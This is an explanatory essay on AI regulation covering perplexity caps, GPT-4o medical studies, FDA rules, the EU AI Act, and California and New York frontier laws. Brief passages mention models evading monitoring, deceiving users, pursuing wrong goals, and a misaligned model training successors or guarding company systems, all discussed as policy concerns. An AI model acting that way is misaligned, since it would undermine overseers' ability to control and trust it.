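Within weeks, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a much simpler measure, how far AI exceeds human ability. They proposed that developers agree on limits and pass each one only with adequate safeguards, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) a way to measure AI's ability. He argues that most modern AI draws its intelligence from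 one process, learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should track how well their models do it.

Perplexity measures this. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over a text of $n$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better. The average inside the brackets, including the minus sign, is called the loss. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

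Perplexity has an advantage over training compute, the measure used in many AI laws. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, and a limit on compute misses those gains. A limit on perplexity would catch the gains that come from better pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised three objections. The first is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The scores below come from a combined index of capability tests. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) report on the comparison.

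| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | baseline | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower | 137 |

The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. A cap just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. But pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a cap would slow developers more now.

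In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open models trained to reason, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the open frontier. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same of the leading companies, but if it holds for them, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. It might do less, because companies would put more effort into the kinds of progress it doesn't limit.

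Kaplan's second objection is that developers could worsen a model's perplexity on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If a developer trained a model with a perplexity of 10 to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, the model's perplexity would rise to about 11.2, though it might be just as good at everything that matters. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and would include one alongside other measures.

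The third objection is that a limit meant to give safety researchers more time could push companies towards a less safe training method. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

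One overall number also cannot distinguish between capabilities. OpenAI got its published figures by testing models on its own code. A model trained without virology data might score almost the same on that code as one trained on every virology paper, so a perplexity limit could not replace a threshold for biology. Pachocki concedes that the measure is detached from tests that a developer could act on, and proposes using it with other measurements.

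Kaplan would add three measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first attempt to measure the third. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they are harder to verify. An auditor with access to a base model can calculate its perplexity on a chosen text in an afternoon, whereas METR needed confidential data to estimate how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and could not publish most of its best evidence.

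## Medical advice from the same model in different deployments

Two medical studies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, measured what happened when particular people used the model for a particular job. A perplexity score doesn't measure this, because it describes a model before anyone uses it. In Britain, members of the public who used GPT-4o to judge medical scenarios did no better than people without it. In Kenya, clinicians made fewer errors when it checked their work.

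### The public and ten medical scenarios

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults in 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and responded as if it were happening to them. They listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance.

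The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
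| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their final answers, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, about the same as the control group.

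Information got lost at two points. First, participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant began with only part of the relevant information, and in 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Second, participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7 per cent.

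The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In several cases, participants using a model scored below 20 per cent on a scenario, although the model alone scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about the same conditions. The researchers then replaced the participants with a second AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

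None of the participants was ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The scenarios covered common conditions, and a chatbot might help more with rare ones that people have never heard of.

### Clinicians in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) is a study of AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most of the patients. GPT-4o checks the electronic record in the background as clinicians fill it in, but they still make every decision. A green tick means the model found no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that they can ignore, and a red pop-up shows a warning that they must read before continuing.

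Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. The study compared nearly 40,000 visits, handled by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool.

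| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the later period, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits. The published figures imply that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 57 to 49 per cent.

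It is less clear that patients did better with the tool. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40 per cent of patients. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

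The doctors rated written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. Still, random assignment and blind rating make it likely that at least some of the difference is real.

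### Why the model's score predicted neither result

Developers have since replaced all the models tested in both studies (OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 by June 2026), so neither study shows how well people do with a current chatbot. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether people using them would do better.

The two studies also differ in too many ways for us to attribute the gap between them to the clinicians' training alone. One counted correct answers in invented scenarios, while the other counted errors in records of real visits. The comparisons within each study are more informative. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7 per cent of the time when tested alone, but people using it did so about a third of the time.

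In Nairobi, the reduction in treatment errors roughly tripled with the same model, although the margins of error for the two periods overlap. During the first month, clinicians with the tool often ignored its red warnings, and slow computers delayed its advice. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the alerts. It also coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. The share stayed at about 40 per cent in the other group, where the tool ran without showing its warnings.

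AI Consult also avoided both problems in the Oxford study. A trained person had already examined the patient and recorded the findings, so the model received more of the information it needed. The same person could judge whether its advice made sense.

Penda preferred a faster model to reasoning models, which do better on difficult health questions but take longer to answer. In early tests, advice had often arrived after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient, and clinicians found it awkward to change course. A model that scored higher on health questions might therefore have done less good in this deployment.

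Another reason not to rely on scores is that developers adjust the prompts and tools around a model to get the best result. *AI as systems, not just models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expresses this as

$$\phi_{\text{reported}}(m) \approx \max_{s \in S(m)} \phi(s)$$

where $S(m)$ is the set of all systems that someone could build on model $m$, and $\phi(s)$ is the score of system $s$. A clinic or a patient uses just one of those systems, which may be far from the best. The formula also leaves out the person using it.

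### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor use their phishing example, in AI Snake Oil, to argue that safety is not a property of a model, because harm depends on context the model lacks. Their 2024 essay makes the same point about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could present the summaries misleadingly.

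Cullen O'Keefe thinks some safety measures belong in the model. One example is training it not to reproduce copyrighted books it has memorised, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept as an exception to their rule. Penda's adjustments to its alerts belong in the deployment, because the right number of interruptions depends on how a clinic works.

The two medical studies can't settle the dispute over misuse, because nobody in them was trying to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the problem of people relying on flawed medical advice, and said that studying models makes sense for that problem. But the studies help show how far Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning extends.

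The models in the Oxford study also lacked context, because participants left out symptoms. Unlike a criminal, who will hide the purpose of a phishing email, a patient with a headache will usually say whether their neck is stiff if asked. A developer could fix part of this problem by training the model to ask better questions, as doctors do. The contradictory advice about the haemorrhage was also a fault in the model. Fixing either problem would help users in many deployments at once, which supports O'Keefe's view.

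Penda's experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since its clinics got much more out of the model without changing it. Even perfect questions from a model would have done little for clinicians who dismissed its warnings.

### How the FDA treats medical software

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, much as it judges a drug for a particular indication. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency looks at intended use, not the underlying technology, and that a product's labelling, instructions and marketing all matter. A product built on GPT-4o may therefore be a device even though GPT-4o itself is not.

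In 2016 the US Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The exclusion applies only if the software advises health professionals, lets them review the reasons for its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on it, and doesn't analyse medical images or signals. Software that gives the same advice to patients doesn't qualify.

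The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion on 6 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that many existing policies remain and the change is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The FDA presented this guidance, and another on wellness products, as promoting innovation in AI, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither specifically mentions AI.

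If Penda sold AI Consult in the United States, it could argue that the tool is excluded from FDA oversight because it shows clinicians the reasons for its advice and leaves the decision to them. The red warnings might count against that argument, since JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight.

A general chatbot can fall outside the FDA's unit for a different reason. If its developer offers it for writing, programming and other general tasks without claiming that it diagnoses disease, it may have no medical intended use, however many people ask it about their symptoms. One survey cited by Bean and colleagues found that one in six American adults consulted chatbots for health information at least monthly. If a company sold the same model to patients as a symptom checker, it would probably be selling a medical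 device. The FDA could then review the symptom checker without reviewing a chatbot that gives the same advice to far more people.

A maker can't always avoid regulation by describing its product differently. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes fitness bands, that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, although Whoop called it a wellness feature. But the FDA can also interpret a product's purpose more leniently even when the sensors haven't changed. According to National Law Review, the agency said in its January 2026 wellness guidance that it would not focus its oversight on products that measure things such as blood glucose.

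In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Both measures describe a deployment, so two products built on GPT-4o could get very different ratings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks the FDA not to apply it to software outside the legal definition of a device. A general chatbot not intended for medical use would then get no rating.

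*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November. Some came from groups of healthcare providers who want developers, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. These groups think developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Developers are best equipped to evaluate the model, but OpenAI could not have learned from its own tests that Penda's clinicians were ignoring red warnings.

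It is also hard to define an intended use for a device that can do much of a doctor's work. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over such devices. American states license doctors for their general competence rather than for one use at a time. A regulator that licensed AI the same way would be judging something much closer to a model or a system than to a deployment.

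### Limits of judging by deployment

Judging each deployment takes a lot of work. McDermid and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle, or in some other arrangement. Engineers who assess the motor apart from any car have to consider every arrangement, which is harder than assessing one design. The difficulty is greater for a chatbot, which has far more uses than a motor.

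The Oxford researchers collected 600 responses for each model. Collecting as many for each combination of 50 uses, four kinds of user and five models would take 600,000 responses, and each new model would require another 120,000. A legislator can reduce the work by listing the uses that need the most scrutiny, as European law does for high-risk uses, but someone has to identify those uses first.

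People also use chatbots in ways developers did not plan. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* discusses reports of mental and physical harm to chatbot users, some of whom had very long conversations that weakened the effect of the model's safety training. A developer who tested only short exchanges would have missed this. The essay recommends a rule from the car industry, where manufacturers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it. Under that rule, a chatbot developer would have to consider health questions whether or not it advertised the product for them. US chemicals law also covers reasonably foreseen uses, not only intended ones.

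A company that runs a model on its own servers can learn about unplanned uses and respond to them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the company can review an account's whole history, which reveals more than a single request. It can also check who its users are. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes using facts such as a user's institutional affiliation to decide which requests to answer, because these are harder to fake than a claim typed into the chat. A hospital pharmacist could then get a full answer about lethal doses, while an anonymous user might not.

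None of this works once a developer has published the weights. Bean and colleagues included Llama 3 because its open weights made it the most likely basis for specialised medical models. Anyone can download it, train it further and offer it as a doctor without telling the FDA or Meta, which made it. A regulator can still act against a company that sells such a product, but may never hear of one that someone runs at home or gives away. The developer's last chance to prevent harm is before release, so it has to judge the model then by all the deployments other people might build.

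## Uses, models and companies in the EU AI Act and California law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, started as a law about uses of AI. Legislators added rules for models during the negotiations, so the Act now has two units of analysis. California has chosen a third, the company, though it still decides which companies to regulate by measuring their models.

### Systems sorted by purpose

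When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it planned to regulate AI systems by their purpose. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. It classes other purposes as high-risk, including deciding who gets a job interview, a loan or a university place. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Most other systems carry few duties or none, although chatbot providers must generally let people know that they are talking to a machine.

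Two systems built on the same model can therefore fall into different classes. Few requirements apply to a tool that drafts advertisements, but the same model becomes part of a high-risk system if a company sells it to rank job applicants. The FDA makes a similar distinction based on whether a maker intends its software to diagnose disease.

Purpose is harder to determine when several systems share a job. One AI agent might collect applicants' CVs, a second summarise them and a third book interviews. A reviewer who looked at each agent separately might not find one that selects applicants. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026). According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the draft covers connected systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A regulator could then judge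 the whole chain of agents as one unit.

### Why the Act also covers models

The 2021 proposal did not clearly cover models without a particular purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and people used it for tasks as different as homework and programming. If the law had regulated AI systems only by their purpose, a company that turned such a model into a recruitment tool would have had all the legal duties, though only the original developer knew how the model had been trained.

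The final Act therefore also gives duties to providers of general-purpose models. They must give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the companies building on a model need to understand it well to meet their own obligations.

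Providers have further duties if a model has "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the Commission may consider, among other criteria, whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

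A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk. The Commission counts safeguards only later, when the provider has to show that it is managing the risk. The EPA treated respirators similarly in 2022, when it judged the risk of methylene chloride without assuming that workers wore them. Anthropic's argument that Fable 5 gave hackers nothing beyond what an older model offered would not have helped it at the first stage, because the argument depended on the classifiers, which are safeguards.

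The Commission also expects the meaning of "most advanced" to change as capabilities improve. A model that qualifies today might not qualify in two years, even if it could do just as much damage. Some developers avoid this problem in their own thresholds by using a fixed past year as the baseline.

### What counts as one model

Developers change their models constantly, so the Commission had to decide when one model ends and another begins. Under its non-binding guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Whatever the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of that model. This makes the unit closer to a model family than to one set of weights. If a company trains one base model into a chatbot, a programming assistant and a version that reasons at length, they all count as a single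 model.

A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

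For one common type of language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just enough for the presumption of systemic risk. A third of this is 4 × 10²⁴. The table shows three ways in which someone might then train the model further.

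| Who trains it further | Extra tokens | Extra operations | Share of original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical software firm | 100 billion | 6 × 10²² | 0.5% | No new model |
| A rival AI company | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 50% | New model, with systemic-risk duties for the rival |
| The original developer | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 50% | Same model as before |

If a rival and the original developer did identical training and ended up with identical weights, only the rival would have made a new model. Even the Commission's definition of a model therefore depends partly on which company does the training.

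The one-third rule can miss small but dangerous changes. Removing a model's refusals to help with weapons takes far less compute than the medical firm used. The Commission's general test could cover this change, because it might significantly raise systemic risk, but the change would fall below the one-third threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden.

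The 10²⁵ threshold is also imprecise in practice. Providers may report estimates with a margin of error of 30 per cent, so a company could report 9 × 10²⁴ for a run that took 1.1 × 10²⁵. They must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they throw away. But when they train a small model to imitate a larger one, they need not count the compute used to train the larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability while staying below the threshold.

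Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on how to define frontier AI, warned that strict duties tied to compute would encourage creative accounting. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and many people split large payments into smaller ones to avoid this. People used a similar tactic against the old export limits on supercomputers, linking machines that were each below the limit.

### Relying on a model already judged safe

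Providers can show that they meet their duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. The Code requires less work for a new model that closely resembles a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full assessment, with acceptable results, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

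A developer can treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions.

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially.

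The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk. Because the comparison covers one risk at a time, a new model could rely on an older one for biological weapons but still need a full evaluation for cyberattacks. Because of the second condition, the rule mostly helps smaller or cheaper versions of existing models. A successor that is clearly better at virology cannot use the rule for biological risk.

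The Code requires only one reference model, whereas the National Academies' method for flame retardants first compared several tested chemicals. The Code's allowance for older models is the weakest part, because it lets a model serve as the standard for others without having gone through the Code's assessment itself.

### A term the Act does not define

The Act defines "general-purpose AI model", but Sun and colleagues point out that it never defines "AI model". Other sources don't settle the definition either. Sun and colleagues screened 896 papers and included only 37. In those studies and the policy documents they reviewed, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some counted twice.

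Most official definitions have been traced to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment, but by 2024 a single OECD document contained five different descriptions, one of which covered almost anything that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD said it had deliberately left liability aside, but the EU adopted much of its wording for a law that has to assign duties.

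Suppose one company connects a language model to a database of court rulings that it can search before answering, and another trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on the same rulings. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, the first company has changed only the system, because the database contains no trained parameters, while the second has changed the model. Customers might not notice the difference, but only the second company has to determine whether its training made it the provider of a new general-purpose model. Either company could still have duties as the provider of a high-risk system if it sells its product to courts.

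Safety filters raise a similar problem because Sun and colleagues generally treat them as part of the system, while the Code of Practice calls for model providers to use them against risks from the model. Sun and colleagues recommend that a company selling a model and its filters as one product should keep all the duties of a model provider, whatever else the product includes.

A company can also use the boundary to defend itself. Clearview AI, which trained a face-recognition system on up to three billion images, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database. But nobody can identify a stranger with the algorithm alone, or easily with the database alone, so judging them separately hides the harm they do together. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because their privacy laws differ. Sun and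 colleagues would revise or abandon their own definition if it no longer matched who controls what.

### Risks sorted without benefits

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A provider can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by showing that its product does a lot of good. The legal scholar Martin Ebers thinks a risk-based law should weigh risks against benefits, including the benefits society loses when people use AI too little.

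Ebers contrasts the Act with EU law on medical devices, under which a manufacturer may justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. For example, if a diagnostic system is more accurate than its rivals but nobody can explain its reasoning, the manufacturer can weigh the extra accuracy against the lack of transparency. The AI Act may apply to the same device, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act permits that trade-off. He also argues that legislators chose the high-risk uses with little evidence, and that the 10²⁵ threshold was a political compromise too, since France and Germany lobbied to keep their own start-ups below it.

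One reply is that legislators can weigh benefits in advance, for whole categories of use. The EU's legislators left most systems with few duties and permitted high-risk systems under conditions instead of banning them. The Commission must also consider likely benefits before it adds a use to the high-risk list. Ebers acknowledges this but wants benefit to be a separate test rather than one factor among many.

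Another reply is that the Act protects rights as well as safety. An employer should not be able to excuse a system that discriminates against disabled applicants by pointing out that it saves money. Ebers agrees that violations of rights are not a matter of degree, but concludes that risk regulation is a poor way to protect rights.

These replies justify the Act's categories better than they justify its treatment of individual products. Under US chemicals law, the EPA also ignores benefits at first, but it considers them when it decides how to restrict each use. The AI Act has no comparable second stage for a particular system, so a hiring tool that reduces discrimination starts with the same duties as one that increases it. Some duties are vague enough, however, for regulators to adjust them to the risk.

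### A ban on one function

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, adding a prohibition with a different unit of analysis. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the ban also applies to providers of general-purpose generators who fail to add reasonable safeguards.

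The ban's unit of analysis is a function, or what a system does, regardless of what its maker says it is for. A company can't avoid the ban by calling its app a photo editor. The ban also has no compute threshold, so it can cover small image generators. One that the European Commission used as an example in its guidelines has a billion parameters and took about 10²³ operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

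A function is a good unit for a ban when hardly anyone has a legitimate need for it. Blocking intimate images also blocks some lawful ones, but that loss is small compared with the loss from a similar ban on finding software flaws, which would stop defenders as well as attackers.

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. The EU is therefore enforcing its rules on models, which it added later, before most of its original rules on uses.

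### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses and rules on models both leave gaps in the regulation of frontier AI. Rules on uses can burden a huge number of people who have little power to reduce the risk. A 2025 Texas bill would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions such as hiring. As they read it, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. But the employer could do nothing about a model that had learned during training to deceive its users.

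Rules on models depend on measurements that can quickly become outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini was probably far below the usual compute thresholds, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Models like it also do better when given more time to work on a question, which training compute does not measure. If a rule were instead triggered by dangerous behaviour, developers could avoid it by not looking for that behaviour.

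Harms can also arise inside a company before it releases anything. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. The danger would then depend partly on the developer's trading strategies and the other software it uses with the model. A developer might also let a model with the wrong goals help train its successors or guard the company's computers, so that one failure spreads to everything the company builds later. Managers might also secretly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures.

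EU law covers some models that have not been released. A provider may have to notify the Commission about a model before training is complete. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it sells, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps with the company's own research might meet neither condition.

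Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open which duties such a developer should have. One possibility is requiring it to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or offering, and to report major decisions between those regular reports. This would avoid having to decide whether an update counts as a new model, a question the Commission took several pages to address.

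They compare AI developers to banks, where a management failure can make a safe product dangerous overnight. With drugs, by contrast, they say that what the manufacturer does after shipping usually doesn't make the product riskier. OxyContin doesn't fit this contrast well, because its harm grew with Purdue's promotion while the tablet stayed the same. If anything, this strengthens their argument for looking at companies.

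One objection is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say less about dangerous models from smaller companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against general thresholds such as staff numbers because they can miss such companies, and it cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with great influence. These thresholds can also cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would largely exclude those firms, but it could still miss small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread widely,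 rules for the largest developers will still be necessary but may not be enough, and they have no very good answer for the other developers.

### California's combination of tests

California adopted much of this approach in the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered individual models based on their training compute and cost.

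SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the revenue threshold by splitting up.

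The four invented companies below all sell their models in Europe and develop them in California.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | EU systemic-risk presumption | SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | $3 billion | Yes | All duties | Covered |
| B | 3 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | $800 million | Yes | Some duties | Not covered |
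| C | 5 × 10²⁵ | $100 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes | None | Covered |
| D | 8 × 10²⁴ | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | No | None | Covered |

California imposes the full set of duties only on companies that meet both tests, so start-ups such as B and large firms such as C that have not trained a frontier model avoid them. But B's model could be as dangerous as A's, and revenue doesn't measure how advanced a company's research is. Company D's many smaller models could be dangerous in combination, but none of its training runs is large enough for SB 53 or for the EU's presumption of systemic risk. In the EU, D would still normally have the ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

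Most of the duties in SB 53 concern the company's conduct. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights from theft and makes sure its staff follow the framework. The law defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model, as well as from releasing it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. These duties address several of the internal harms that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

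California's law still uses the model as a unit in places. Frontier developers must publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, so they have to decide what counts as new. The law does not assess net benefit for any of these units. It requires companies to disclose how they handle severe risks and leaves them to decide whether a model is worth releasing.

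### New York and federal proposals

New York has moved from a test based on a company's spending to one based on its revenue. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. It also covered some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, which the EU's compute count largely misses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, including the revenue test of $500 million. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator, which also supervises banks, will oversee them.

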